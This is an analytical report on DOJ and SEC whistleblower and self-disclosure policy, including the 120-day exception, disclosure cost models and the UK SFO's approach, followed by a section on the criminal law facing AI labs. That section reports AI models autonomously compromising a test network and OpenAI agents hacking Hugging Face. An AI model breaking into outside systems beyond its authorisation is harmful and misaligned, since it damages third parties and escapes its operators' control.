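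The ruling gives employees a reason to contact the SEC before they say anything at work. The US Chamber of Commerce had supported the narrow definition to limit expensive lawsuits against companies. But as the Congressional Research Service notes, commentators thought that definition could cost companies more in the end by sending employees straight to the regulator.

DOJ's pilot rewards employees for reporting internally, but Dodd-Frank does not protect those who report only internally. Employees can largely avoid this conflict by reporting to the company and the government on the same day, since the pilot gives credit for simultaneous reports. However, Dodd-Frank requires the government report to go to the SEC. Its definition of a whistleblower does not mention DOJ, so someone who submits information only to the pilot is probably not protected by Dodd-Frank.

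### Whether awards draw reports away from companies

When the SEC's programme began, many people worried that it would undermine companies' compliance systems, because employees could claim an award without reporting internally. The SEC's early figures looked reassuring. Crowell & Moring's *2015 SEC Whistleblower Report Highlights Successes and Trends* reports that about 80% of the whistleblowers had complained internally or knew that the company was aware of the problem. The figure for 2016 award recipients, which the Supreme Court cited in *Digital Realty*, was also about 80%. JD Supra gives more than 75% for 2021.

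*Going Dark(er)* (Platt, 2023) found that every SEC annual report since fiscal year 2014 had included the share of insiders receiving awards who had first reported internally, until the 2022 report dropped the figure without explanation. The 2025 report does not include it either.

The published figures cover only people who won awards. If 20 employees had gone straight to the SEC with tips that earned no award, the percentages would not have changed. The figures also leave out employees who reported internally and went no further. The SEC had no comparable figure from before the programme, so the percentages cannot show whether the prospect of an award changed anyone's behaviour.

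The False Claims Act lawsuits give a broader picture because they include cases that failed. Of the 1,666 employee whistleblowers whose court documents the researchers obtained, 897 (54%) reported internally first. That may be an undercount, since the researchers counted only people who clearly described an internal report. Suits by employees who had skipped internal reporting settled slightly more often than the others, at about 30% against 25%, so the SEC's omission of failed cases does not seem to explain why its figure is higher, at 80%. Some of the gap may come from the SEC's looser definition in 2015, which included people who merely knew that the company was aware of the problem.

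Dey and colleagues studied the effect of larger rewards using three appeals court rulings that made lawsuits more lucrative in some parts of the country. A 1994 ruling limited DOJ's power over settlements in cases it had not joined. A 2002 ruling let damages exceed the amount in the original complaint. A third ruling, in a case appealed in 2007, allowed penalties far larger than the damages. The researchers compared courts bound by each ruling with other courts, before and after the change.

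The affected courts received 6.9% more lawsuits, but the share of employees' suits that had begun with an internal report did not fall. The 95% confidence interval ran from a drop of 1.5 percentage points to a rise of 3.3, so a large shift away from internal reporting is unlikely. The researchers suggest that larger rewards persuaded more people to go on to sue. This fits the 2010 study's finding that insiders often went to court because of how their company had responded.

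This is the strongest evidence against the companies' fear, but the researchers could see an internal report only if a lawsuit followed, so they could not count employees who told the company, accepted its answer and never sued. The rulings also increased an existing reward rather than introducing a new one. And False Claims Act whistleblowers have to bring a lawsuit, while a DOJ or SEC whistleblower only has to submit a tip, which is easier and might make employees more willing to skip the company.

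Among employees who reported internally before suing, 38% went to their supervisor and 34% to top management, while only 2% to 4% used a hotline. Dey and colleagues cite Stubben and Welch (2020) to suggest that hotlines may resolve most complaints before they become lawsuits, in which case those complaints would not appear in this data. Another possible explanation is that some hotlines do not work. Dey and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Soltes of 250 companies, which found that 20% had obstacles to reporting, such as wrong phone numbers or broken websites.

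Awards could also reduce internal reports by reducing wrongdoing. Platt cites a 2022 study by Berger and Lee as evidence that the SEC's programme deterred certain types of securities fraud. If it did, a company that received fewer complaints after 2010 may have had less fraud. A count of internal reports cannot show whether fraud fell or employees took their complaints elsewhere.

Companies can compete with the government by paying for internal reports themselves, and some do. Dey and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Xu and Ziegenfuss, in which internal auditors were more likely to report wrongdoing when their employer offered an incentive. Pope and Lee found much the same among MBA students in 2013, but the students were not risking a job, so their answers are weak evidence of what a frightened employee would do. ASIS International's *Whistleblowing Money v. Motivation* (2018) describes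 researchers' concern that payment can backfire through motivational crowding, in which a financial reward weakens a person's other reasons for acting. An employee who would have reported out of conscience might start to ask whether the money is worth the trouble.

### False and delayed reports

Critics of rewards argue that they attract people with a grudge or a weak case, who then waste companies' and investigators' time. Some evidence supports this. Fewer than 30% of the False Claims Act suits ended in a settlement, which Dey and colleagues take to suggest that most lacked merit or strong enough evidence. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, of which about 12,000 came from two individuals. Those two people burden the SEC's staff, but their tips are little evidence of how an ordinary employee responds to the chance of an award.

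A better test is whether the quality of cases falls when rewards rise. In the study of the three rulings, case quality seemed to improve. DOJ's investigations became 36.5% longer, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the information was worth investigating further. The share of suits that DOJ joined rose by 3.2%, and the share that settled rose by 3%.

These results are less decisive than they look, because rulings that increase damages and penalties also give companies more reason to settle weak cases. The researchers acknowledge that the 1994 ruling may have led DOJ to join more suits to prevent collusive settlements. They tried to rule out a general change in DOJ's behaviour by checking cases it had brought without a whistleblower, where they found much smaller effects. This check helps with that question but not with collusive settlements, since those cases had no whistleblower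 who could make such a deal. Still, if bigger rewards had mainly produced worthless suits, DOJ would probably have dismissed them quickly, shortening its investigations.

Someone suing under the False Claims Act normally has to persuade a lawyer to take the case, which filters out many weak claims. The pilot has no such filter, so it relies more on penalties. DOJ can permanently bar anyone who makes three frivolous submissions or knowingly lies even once about something important. The SEC has a similar power over frivolous award claims and barred five people in 2025. These rules should discourage liars and serial complainants, but they do less to prevent reports from honest employees who misread an innocent transaction, whom DOJ would not want to frighten away.

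The other worry is that employees will delay reporting. An award is a share of the forfeiture, so a whistleblower could earn more by letting a crime continue. Someone who knows of a bribery scheme that has made only $600,000 would get nothing from the pilot, but might get $600,000 if they waited until the scheme had made enough for a net forfeiture of $2 million.

Waiting is risky, though, because a colleague may report first or DOJ may discover the scheme on its own. DOJ can also reduce an award for unreasonable delay, and it considers whether the employee did anything to stop the crime and when they told the company. An early internal report therefore helps an employee explain why they went to DOJ later.

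The SEC reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay in fiscal year 2025, so even some successful whistleblowers wait too long to report. But the total does not show why they waited. Some may have hoped for a bigger payment, while others may have feared losing their jobs or believed the company would deal with the problem.

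## The 120-day deadline and the company's decision to report

A company's report normally counts as voluntary only if DOJ does not already know about the misconduct, so an employee who tips off prosecutors first can deprive the company of its best chance of leniency. DOJ made such tips more likely when it announced its whistleblower awards pilot in August 2024, so it created an exception on the same day. A company that hears of misconduct from an employee can still earn a declination if it reports to DOJ within 120 days of hearing about it, even if the employee reported to DOJ first.

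### What the exception requires

The Justice Department's *Temporary Amendment to the Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* applies when a whistleblower reports both to the company and to the department. The company can still qualify for leniency "even if the whistleblower submits to the Department before the company self-discloses", if it reports the conduct "within 120 days after receiving the whistleblower's internal report" and meets the policy's other requirements for a voluntary self-disclosure and a declination.

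In May 2025 the Department of Justice moved this wording almost unchanged into the Criminal Division's main policy. It kept the phrase "presumption of a declination", although elsewhere in the new policy it promised a declination outright. Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* notes that the March 2026 version dropped the word "presumption".

The March 2026 policy also tightened the deadline. As quoted by Cleary Gottlieb, it requires the company to report "as soon as reasonably practicable but no later than 120 days" after the internal report. A company that confirms a bribe on day 30 and waits until day 119 could therefore lose the exception.

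Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 text requires the company to report before DOJ contacts it, and the law firms that describe the 2026 wording mention no such condition. But when Nicole Argentieri, a senior Criminal Division official, announced the exception, she said that the company had to report within 120 days "and before the department reaches out to the company" (*Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks*).

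It can also be unclear when the 120 days begin, because the 2025 wording does not specify who at the company must receive the internal report. JD Supra's June 2025 article *The Risks of Rushing In* warns that companies with decentralised reporting systems may struggle to meet the deadline. In the earlier bribery example, the finance clerk might raise the false invoice with the regional manager who approved the bribe. If that counts as an internal report, the company could lose weeks before anyone at head office hears about it.

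### Four sequences by date

Suppose the clerk learns that the consultancy fee was a bribe. The table shows how the order of events affects the company, assuming that it cooperates fully, remediates and has no aggravating circumstances.

| Sequence | What happens | Likely result for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Company first | The clerk tells the compliance office on 1 March. The company reports on 1 May. The clerk goes to DOJ on 15 June. | Declination under the ordinary rules |
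| Employee first, after an internal report | The clerk tells the compliance office on 1 March and DOJ on 20 March. The company reports on 1 June, day 92. | Declination under the exception, if the company could not reasonably have reported sooner |
| Employee first, with no internal report | The clerk tells only DOJ, on 1 March. The company finds the bribe itself and reports on 1 May. | Near miss: a non-prosecution agreement and 50% to 75% off the fine |
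| DOJ calls on day 60 | The clerk tells the compliance office on 1 March and DOJ on 20 March. DOJ contacts the company on 30 April. The company reports on 10 May. | Disputed |

A company that receives an internal report usually won't know whether the employee has also gone to DOJ. If nobody has, the company can rely on the ordinary test of reasonable promptness, which companies have often met by reporting within about six months. If the employee has, the company needs the exception, which requires it to report within 120 days. A cautious company will therefore treat day 120 as the deadline in both cases.

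The rule is harshest on a company whose employee reported only to DOJ. The company may have found the bribe and reported it within days, but DOJ already knew, and the 120-day period starts only with an internal report. Argentieri said DOJ wanted companies to invest in strong internal reporting structures, and this rule gives them a reason to. But even when a company has a good hotline, an employee may still prefer not to use it.

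Lawyers disagree about whether a company can still qualify if DOJ calls on day 60. JD Supra's article reads the 2025 exception as waiving only the rule about DOJ's prior knowledge. The company would still have to report before "an imminent threat of disclosure or government investigation", and a prosecutor's call seems to be such a threat. Davis Polk reads the 2026 exception as lifting both conditions, so a company could still qualify after the call.

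Davis Polk's reading has some logic, because a whistleblower's tip is likely to create an imminent threat of investigation. If that threat disqualified the company, few companies could use the exception. But prosecutors could accept this argument about the tip and still decide that a company can no longer self-report voluntarily once they have called it. Argentieri's speech supports that narrower view, although it is older than the current policy and does not override its wording. Until DOJ clarifies this, a company that has received a call should report at once and not assume it has until day 120.

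Even near-miss treatment may then be uncertain, because it requires a good-faith self-report. If the company tells DOJ only what the prosecutor has just asked about, DOJ could decide that the company did not self-report at all, and the company would fall to the lowest level of leniency.

### When reporting pays

A company that has confirmed a crime can compare the cost of disclosing it with the expected cost of silence. Suppose it earned $20 million from bribery and would have to return that money to get a declination. The investigation, lawyers and other costs would add $15 million, so disclosure would cost $35 million. If the company stays silent and DOJ discovers the crime, it would bear the same $35 million plus $100 million in fines and lost business, for a total of $135 million.

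expected cost of silence = chance of discovery × $135 million

Disclosure becomes cheaper once the chance of discovery passes 35 ÷ 135, or about 26%.

| Chance of discovery | Expected cost of silence | Cost of disclosure | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $20.25 million | $35 million | Silence |
| 26% | $35.1 million | $35 million | About equal |
| 40% | $54 million | $35 million | Disclosure |

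If the prospect of an award makes employees more willing to go to DOJ, and the chance of discovery rises from 15% to 40%, the company's best choice changes from silence to disclosure. DOJ would then get a report without offering the company more leniency.

The increase to 40% is an assumption, and probably a high one for companies in general. Dey and colleagues found a 6.9% increase in lawsuits, and a proportional rise would take a 15% chance of discovery only to about 16%, although introducing an award might have more effect than increasing an existing one. A 40% chance is more plausible for a company that has already received an internal complaint, because at least one employee knows about the crime and cares enough to report it.

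The chance of discovery also depends on the type of crime. Steptoe's *Recalibrating the Disclosure Decision*, a law firm's analysis from 2026, describes detection as close to certain for systematic false billing of federal health programmes, where the government holds the claims data and whistleblowers often sue. Detection has historically been much less likely for foreign bribery, and sanctions and export control offences fall in between. Awards may not change the decision in health care, because disclosure was already the better choice. They matter most where the chance of discovery without them is somewhat below the threshold for disclosure.

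Steptoe expects that chance to rise as AI makes it easier to search payment records, company ownership data and documents in several languages. The same tools can reveal old offences, so a company that decided to stay silent in 2018 may need to reconsider. This weakens the case for waiting, because a crime that seems hidden today may be easy to find in five years.

Investigation costs can weigh against disclosure. Steptoe cites figures from Stanford's FCPA Clearinghouse showing that the average publicly disclosed foreign bribery investigation lasts about 39 months and costs nearly $1.6 million a month, or about $62 million in total. If the company in the example had to spend $62 million instead of $15 million, disclosure would cost $82 million. Discovery after silence would cost $182 million, because the company would have to pay for an investigation then too. The threshold would rise to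 45%, so even a 40% chance of discovery would not justify disclosure. The average probably overstates the cost for most companies, since investigations that become public tend to be large, but it shows that the cost of an investigation can matter as much as the leniency.

A company's attitude to risk also matters. A smaller company that could survive a $35 million loss but not a $135 million one might sensibly disclose even when the chance of discovery is below 26%.

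### When the company does not know whether a crime occurred

An internal complaint may be wrong. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the consultancy fee was genuine, so that no crime occurred and the company has no profit to return. If the company discloses immediately, it still spends $15 million and has a 50% chance of having to return $20 million, for an expected cost of $25 million. If it stays silent and DOJ has a 40% chance of discovering any crime, the expected cost is half of $54 million, or $27 million.

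The gap between disclosure and silence has shrunk from $19 million to $2 million, and the threshold has risen from 26% to 37%. The company would do better to investigate before choosing. Suppose that $5 million of the $15 million pays for finding out whether there was a crime, and the other $10 million covers dealing with DOJ. The company can spend the $5 million first and disclose only if it finds a crime:

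expected cost of investigating first = $5 million + ½ × ($10 million + $20 million) = $20 million

That saves $5 million compared with immediate disclosure. It also keeps the company from reporting a genuine consultancy fee to DOJ as possible misconduct and naming the people involved.

Without the exception, though, a company that investigates first loses the declination if there was a crime and the clerk goes to DOJ during the investigation. Suppose near-miss treatment adds a $30 million fine. With an even chance of a crime, the average loss is $15 million when the clerk goes to DOJ first, so investigating is worthwhile only if the chance of the clerk doing so is below one in three. If the clerk also reported internally, the exception removes the risk of losing the declination this way for up to 120 days. It is most valuable to companies facing doubtful allegations, because they have the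 most to gain from checking before they report.

### What the economic theory adds

The standard theory of self-reporting comes from Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). They show that the government can get offenders to report by setting the penalty for those who do slightly below what they would face on average if they stayed silent. Deterrence barely changes, because the average penalty is about the same either way. The government saves the cost of finding offenders who report, and those offenders face a certain penalty instead of a risky one.

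Their theory implies a limit to what leniency can achieve in the example. At a 15% chance of discovery, the company would report only if doing so cost less than $20.25 million. But even with no fine, it must return $20 million and spend $15 million, a total of $35 million. DOJ could close the gap only by letting the company keep almost $15 million of its profits from bribery, which would be hard to defend. Once DOJ has promised not to prosecute, it can do more to encourage reports by raising the chance of discovery, for example through whistleblower awards.

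Under the same theory, the declination seems too generous for a company with a 40% chance of discovery. DOJ could fine the company up to $19 million and disclosure would still be the cheaper choice. Waiving the fine cuts the company's expected cost of committing the crime from $54 million to $35 million. But DOJ does not know each company's chance of discovery, and it needs a rule that companies with low chances will also accept. Prosecutors can restore some of the lost deterrence if they charge the individuals responsible.

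Kaplow and Shavell treat the offender as a single person who knows about the offence, but a company has to find out what its employees have done. Jennifer Arlen, a law professor at New York University, argues in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) that the law can discourage companies from looking. Closer monitoring deters some crimes but also uncovers more of those that still happen, so a company that is liable for every crime it uncovers may prefer to monitor less.

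Suppose a hotline would lead the company to discover and disclose every bribe, at a cost of $35 million each. Without the hotline, DOJ has a 15% chance of discovering a bribe, and the expected cost is $20.25 million per bribe. Before counting the cost of running it, the hotline then saves money only if it prevents at least 42% of the bribes. If awards have raised the chance of discovery to 40%, the expected cost of an undisclosed bribe is $54 million, and the hotline saves money even if it prevents none.

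The exception strengthens that incentive because only a company that received an internal report can use it. It does not fully solve Arlen's problem, because a company whose employees are unlikely to go to DOJ may still find it cheaper not to know about misconduct.

Other economists have studied what happens when several offenders can report one another. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency* (2020), Claudia Landeo and Kathryn Spier show that giving more leniency to those who report earlier can make offenders race to report, which speeds up detection and strengthens deterrence. Joseph Harrington's *Corporate Leniency Programs when Firms have Private Information* (2013) finds a similar pressure in price-fixing cartels, where a company may apply for leniency even if it thinks prosecution is unlikely, because it fears that another member will apply first.

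DOJ's rules create a race of this kind between a company and its employees, but the exception partly suspends it. When the clerk reports both internally and to DOJ, the clerk can receive an award and the company can receive a declination, regardless of who reaches DOJ first. This is sensible because the case for a race is weaker when one side does not know whether there was a crime. Members of a cartel generally know that they fixed prices, while a board that has just received an anonymous complaint about an invoice may know almost nothing about what happened.

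### Managers who lose when the company reports

The calculations so far treat the company as one decision-maker, but managers decide whether to report, and some of them may be guilty. A company that wants leniency must name everyone involved, so a report that saves shareholders money can ruin the manager who approved the bribe.

Suppose exposure would cost the regional manager $5 million in lost pay, legal fees and the risk of prison. The manager has a 90% chance of suffering this loss if the company discloses the bribe, and a 40% chance, equal to the risk of discovery, if it stays silent. Disclosure therefore raises the manager's expected loss from $2 million to $4.5 million, while saving the company $19 million. The manager would have to own about 13% of the company for their share of the saving to cover the $2.5 million increase.

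The manager can dismiss the complaint as a misunderstanding, keep the investigation narrow or ask for more time until the 120 days have passed, all without openly arguing for concealment. Managers who took no part in the bribe may resist too, since the company may have to discipline them for poor oversight.

Companies can reduce the problem by taking the decision to report away from anyone the complaint might implicate, much as Cognizant excluded its two accused executives from the investigation. A small company whose founder is implicated may have no independent director to make the decision.

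Awards make it harder for managers to keep a crime quiet, because an employee can take a complaint to DOJ if the company does not act on it. A guilty manager might also decide to go to prosecutors first. According to JD Supra's article, several US Attorneys' Offices had policies encouraging participants in corporate crime to report themselves. A manager who does so might avoid prosecution and leave the company with only near-miss treatment. The exception would not apply, because a confession to prosecutors is not an internal report.

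### Whether haste can backfire

The launch of the Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program (WHIP) in October 2026 revived an old complaint about these deadlines. In November, Law360's *Racing Against Whistleblowers Could Cost Companies* reported that experts were concerned the programme would push companies to rush their investigations and report before a whistleblower did, which could backfire in some cases.

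Lawyers had made similar objections to the 120-day limit from the start. Hogan Lovells' *It's the final countdown... for self-disclosure under DOJ's amended Corporate Enforcement Policy* warned that the limit left less time to assess complex allegations such as foreign bribery and might lead to costly disclosures. Steptoe puts the average foreign bribery investigation at 39 months, about ten times the limit, although much of that time comes after a company has reported.

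JD Supra's article describes two ways a hurried report could hurt a company. Prosecutors might treat an incomplete account as a failure to cooperate fully, and the company would then lose its declination. They might also take it as a sign that the company can't detect misconduct properly, and impose an outside monitor.

DOJ's policy already addressed much of this. According to the National Law Review, under the March 2026 version DOJ expects a company to report "even when a company has not yet completed an internal investigation". It would be inconsistent for prosecutors to invite an incomplete report and then punish the company for what was missing. DOJ declined to prosecute Balt after such a report, which suggests that prosecutors generally don't do this.

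But that answer doesn't help a company that later finds there was no crime. By then it has paid its lawyers, told prosecutors about its employees and perhaps drawn the attention of other regulators, and it can't take the report back. Steptoe adds that a company which reports early commits itself to giving DOJ facts it does not yet have. This can be especially damaging in sanctions cases, because each prohibited transaction may count as a separate violation and the company could lose its export licences.

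An early report can also slow the company's own investigation. DOJ may ask the company to postpone employee interviews that could interfere with the government's investigation. Such requests must be limited in time, and Paul, Weiss notes that since March 2026 they must also serve a "specific investigative purpose". Even so, the company may have to wait for DOJ's permission to question the only person who can explain the invoice.

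WHIP adds to the pressure because the basic eligibility criteria that the Department of Justice lists do not include telling the employer. If an employee goes straight to DOJ, the company has no internal report and so no exception to rely on.

Even if the employee reports internally, the company may be unsure whether the exception in the 2025 policy applies to a tip to WHIP. The exception's title refers only to the 2024 pilot, but its text covers any "whistleblower submission to the Department". The broader reading makes more sense, since a company cannot control which programme its employee chooses. DOJ could clarify this in one sentence.

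The critics' case is strongest when allegations are doubtful and hard to check. When a company already has clear evidence of a bribe, more time mainly lets it look for reasons not to report. DOJ's phrase "as soon as reasonably practicable" can cover both situations if prosecutors apply it flexibly, but the 120-day limit is fixed, even for complicated cases.

### Early and anonymous talks in the UK

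The UK's Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which investigates and prosecutes major fraud and bribery, has tried to make the decision easier by letting companies talk to it before they commit to reporting. The *SFO Cooperation Guidance* (2025), updated on 13 October 2026, allows lawyers for a company considering a report to ask to meet the SFO's Director of Legal Services. The company may stay anonymous at this stage. The meeting can cover whether the SFO is the right agency to approach, and the SFO's intelligence staff receive a note of the contact.

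The SFO's guidance has no equivalent of the 120-day limit. A company must report within a reasonable time, depending on the circumstances. If it has direct evidence of an offence, the SFO expects a report soon afterwards. If the evidence is less clear, the SFO accepts that the company may need to investigate further before reporting, but does not expect a full investigation. This fits the earlier calculation better than a fixed limit because it gives more time to a company that is unsure whether a crime occurred.

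The SFO also sets deadlines for itself. It aims to reply to a self-reporting company within 48 business hours, decide within six months whether to open an investigation, and finish settlement talks within six months of the company agreeing to negotiate.

The UK offers a smaller reward for reporting than the United States. A company that reports promptly and cooperates fully can expect an invitation to negotiate a deferred prosecution agreement, unless there are exceptional circumstances, and a court must approve any agreement. DOJ promises a declination. If a UK agreement added a $30 million penalty in the example, disclosure would cost $65 million and would pay off only if the chance of discovery were above 48%. A company that stays silent may still get a deferred prosecution agreement if it cooperates in an exemplary way after the SFO finds out, which further weakens the case for reporting.

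The SFO also expects a company's self-report to include the known facts about the individuals involved, whether they work inside or outside the company, so managers at UK companies have the same reason to resist.

In *UK SFO Offers Companies Early Dialogue but the Self-Reporting Dilemma Remains* (2026), WilmerHale welcomes the anonymous talks but sees them as largely formalising what the SFO already did. It doubts they can offer much comfort. If the lawyers describe the case only in general terms, the SFO can give only a general answer, but the detail needed for a useful answer may reveal which company they represent. The guidance does not explain how the SFO will treat information from these talks, so a company could expose itself before deciding to report.

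## Which discoveries at an AI lab a prosecutor can act on

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, they did so without human help in every run they completed. The conditions favoured the models, because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network and a setup error had given them extra access at the start. A researcher who got this result inside a lab might want to report it to the authorities, but a federal prosecutor could not act on it.

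### Why a dangerous capability is not a crime

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. The institute set up the test itself, so the models had permission to attack. No federal criminal law forbids a company from training a model that could break into other people's networks, either. Without an offence, DOJ has no prosecution to decline, so a lab that reported the result would gain nothing under the CEP. An employee who reported it could not receive an award under the whistleblower pilot, because awards are a share of forfeited money and there would be no forfeiture.

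Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had itself published a similar warning, which described a serious danger but was not an admission of a crime. The company wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of its safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

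It is less clear whether a prosecutor can act when a model attacks a real target. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* describes how OpenAI's autonomous agents hacked Hugging Face, an outside platform where developers share AI models, in 2026. The hacking law still applies only if someone intended the break-in. A company is responsible for its employees' crimes, but an AI agent is not an employee, so prosecutors would probably have to find a person at the company who intended the agents to enter systems without authorization.

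A second incident could be harder to defend than the first if a manager knew that the lab's agents had attacked outside systems and ran them again under the same conditions. A jury can infer intent when someone goes ahead despite being practically certain of the result, although knowing about a risk is not the same as intending the result.

### Misleading investors

Even when a finding does not reveal a crime, what people do or say about it can be criminal. To prove wire fraud, prosecutors must show a scheme to obtain money or property through materially false statements, an intent to defraud, and the use of an interstate electronic communication, such as an email. Securities fraud covers deception in connection with buying or selling shares or other securities, and to win a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove that the person acted wilfully. A false statement is material to investors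 if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

Neither offence requires the company to be listed on a stock exchange. In January 2022 a jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes of defrauding investors in Theranos, a private company whose blood tests did not work as she had claimed. The same jury acquitted her of the charges concerning patients, although patients were the ones a wrong test result could harm.

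It could be fraud if a lab tells investors that its model refuses 90% of hacking requests when its executives have seen an internal test in which it refused only 60%. Labs do publish such figures. OpenAI, for example, reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of tests designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nothing suggests that these numbers are false, but prosecutors can compare a specific number with a lab's internal records, and they could do much less with a statement that the lab takes safety seriously.

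Even a specific claim can be hard to prove false, because tests of the same model can support different conclusions. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking abilities, reports that Astra solved none of the Elite challenges in one suite but 39% of the Hard ones, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A lab that told investors its model could not carry out the most difficult attacks could point to the Elite result, while a critic could point to the UK institute's network. Prosecutors would have to show that the executive who made the claim did not believe it.

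Staying silent is usually safer for a company than lying. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), a civil case, the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the part of the SEC's main anti-fraud rule that covers misleading statements, but that a half-truth can. A federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue Alphabet in 2021, and Facebook in 2023, over warnings that described a risk as hypothetical when it had allegedly already occurred. A lab could make the same mistake by warning that future models "may" develop dangerous hacking abilities after its researchers had found them in a current one.

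### What changed when Anthropic's shares began trading

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company had sold 980 million of them at $83 each, for about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Lying to its private investors was already a crime, but the listing greatly increased the number of statements the offence could cover.

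A listed company must regularly report to the SEC, including on its material risks. Its chief executive and chief financial officer must certify the periodic reports that contain its accounts. An officer who knowingly certifies a report that does not meet the legal requirements faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if they do so wilfully. The *Macquarie* ruling gives listed companies less protection, because the SEC can still take action against them for leaving required information out of their filings.

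Anthropic therefore has to decide whether a serious capability finding matters enough to investors to belong in its filings. Most such findings probably don't, since labs routinely test for dangerous abilities and investors expect them to find some. A finding that forced the company to postpone a major model or withdraw a product would be more likely to qualify, because it could affect revenue. A capability that endangers the public but not the company's income may never have to be disclosed there.

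The SEC could already pay for tips about fraud on Anthropic's private investors. Since the listing, Sarbanes-Oxley has also protected employees who report internally what they reasonably believe is fraud on shareholders. To be protected, an employee who complains only that a model is dangerous would still have to connect the complaint to a kind of fraud or securities violation that the law covers.

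Now that the lab has a share price, an employee who knows of an unpublished finding that would move it can also commit insider trading by selling shares.

### False statements to a federal agency

Lying to a federal agency about a matter within its jurisdiction is a crime, even if the person is not under oath and gains nothing from the lie. Prosecutors must show that the statement was false and material, and that the person made it knowingly and wilfully, meaning they knew it was false and that lying was unlawful. The same law covers hiding a material fact by a trick or scheme, though courts generally require that the person had a legal duty to reveal the fact.

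The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models from companies that agree to take part. A lab that gave the centre a falsified test result could be committing this offence, but one that declined to take part and said nothing would not. Lying to the UK institute would not normally be an offence under this law either, because the institute belongs to another country's government.

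The General Motors case shows how prosecutors use the law when a product is dangerous. They charged the company with concealing a defect from its safety regulator and with wire fraud against customers, but not with making or selling a dangerous car. The defect was an ignition switch that could cut the engine while a car was moving and disable the airbags. In 2015 the company admitted that it had failed to tell the regulator about the switch, accepted a deferred prosecution agreement and forfeited $900 million.

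General Motors had a legal duty to report safety defects within days of finding them. Federal law imposes no such general duty on AI labs, although some state and European laws require them to report incidents. Prosecutors therefore have a much weaker concealment case against a lab that says nothing to federal agencies than they had against General Motors.

### Fraud in a government contract

In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A lab commits fraud if it deceives the government to win a contract or get paid under one. Selling the department a model that is good at hacking is not fraud, and the department may want such a model.

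The Major Fraud Act applies to schemes to defraud the United States in contracts worth at least $1 million. Prosecutors must prove that the person acted knowingly and with intent to defraud. They can also charge wire fraud or knowingly submitting a false claim for payment. In October 2024 the defence company Raytheon accepted a deferred prosecution agreement on two counts of major fraud, admitting that it had given the Defense Department false cost information in contract negotiations.

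No comparable case against an AI lab is public, but suppose a contract requires a lab to test each version of a model for security flaws before delivery, and the lab certifies tests it never ran. The lab would not have a complete defence even if the model worked perfectly. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), which concerned painting contracts for public works in Philadelphia, the Supreme Court held that someone who wins a contract through material lies can be guilty of wire fraud even if they did not intend the customer to lose money.

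The civil False Claims Act sets a lower standard. The government or a whistleblower has to show that the company knew its claim was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded the truth. An executive who signs a safety certificate without asking whether anyone ran the tests could expose the lab to damages of three times the government's loss, even if the executive committed no crime.

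*DOJ’s Newly Established National Fraud Enforcement Division Announces New Structure* (Stellmach, Schachter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new division told prosecutors to treat procurement fraud, including billing fraud and delivery of a different product from the one ordered, as a "critical priority". The division expected to have about 500 lawyers and other staff by late August 2026. A separate section of the Civil Division continues to handle False Claims Act suits, so a lab that earns a declination under the CEP could still face a civil suit over the same conduct.

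A whistleblower with a defence case should not expect a quick answer. Kelley Drye's *DOJ’s National Fraud Enforcement Division Announces Five Priority Areas* describes a faster initial review of 60 to 120 days, but only for False Claims Act suits about federally funded benefit programmes that states administer.

### Export controls and sanctions

Export controls restrict what a company may send abroad, including advanced AI chips and some technical knowledge. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. Sanctions restrict dealings with particular countries, companies and people. Violating either is a crime only if the person acts wilfully, which means they know the conduct is illegal, even if they don't know which rule it breaks. The government can impose civil penalties without proving wilfulness.

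Prosecutors have won such cases in the AI supply chain. In July 2025 DOJ announced that Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, had agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls through sales to a Chinese military university. Its criminal penalties came to nearly $118 million, including about $45 million in forfeiture. In December 2025 DOJ disclosed that a Texas company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in a scheme to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's AI chips.

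Neither company was an AI lab, but a lab could commit the same offence by knowingly shipping restricted chips to a forbidden buyer, or violate sanctions by knowingly selling its services to a sanctioned company. These offences depend less on how dangerous a model is than on where it or the hardware goes. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have restricted exports of the most advanced models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. But in May it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

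If foreign hackers steal a model's weights, the lab is the victim and has not wilfully exported anything. But its executives may commit one of the offences above if they then tell investors or a federal agency that nobody took the weights.

### Destroying records

A 2002 law makes it a crime to destroy, alter or falsify a record with intent to obstruct a federal investigation or another matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The maximum sentence is 20 years. The law also applies to acts in contemplation of an investigation that hasn't begun.

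Whether deleting a record is a crime depends on why someone deleted it. A lab that automatically deletes test transcripts after 90 days commits no crime by following its schedule. But if an executive hears that a federal agency is about to ask for the transcripts and orders staff to delete them first, the deletion can be a felony, even if everything in the transcripts was lawful. This may be the most direct way for a lab to incur criminal liability over a finding that revealed no crime.

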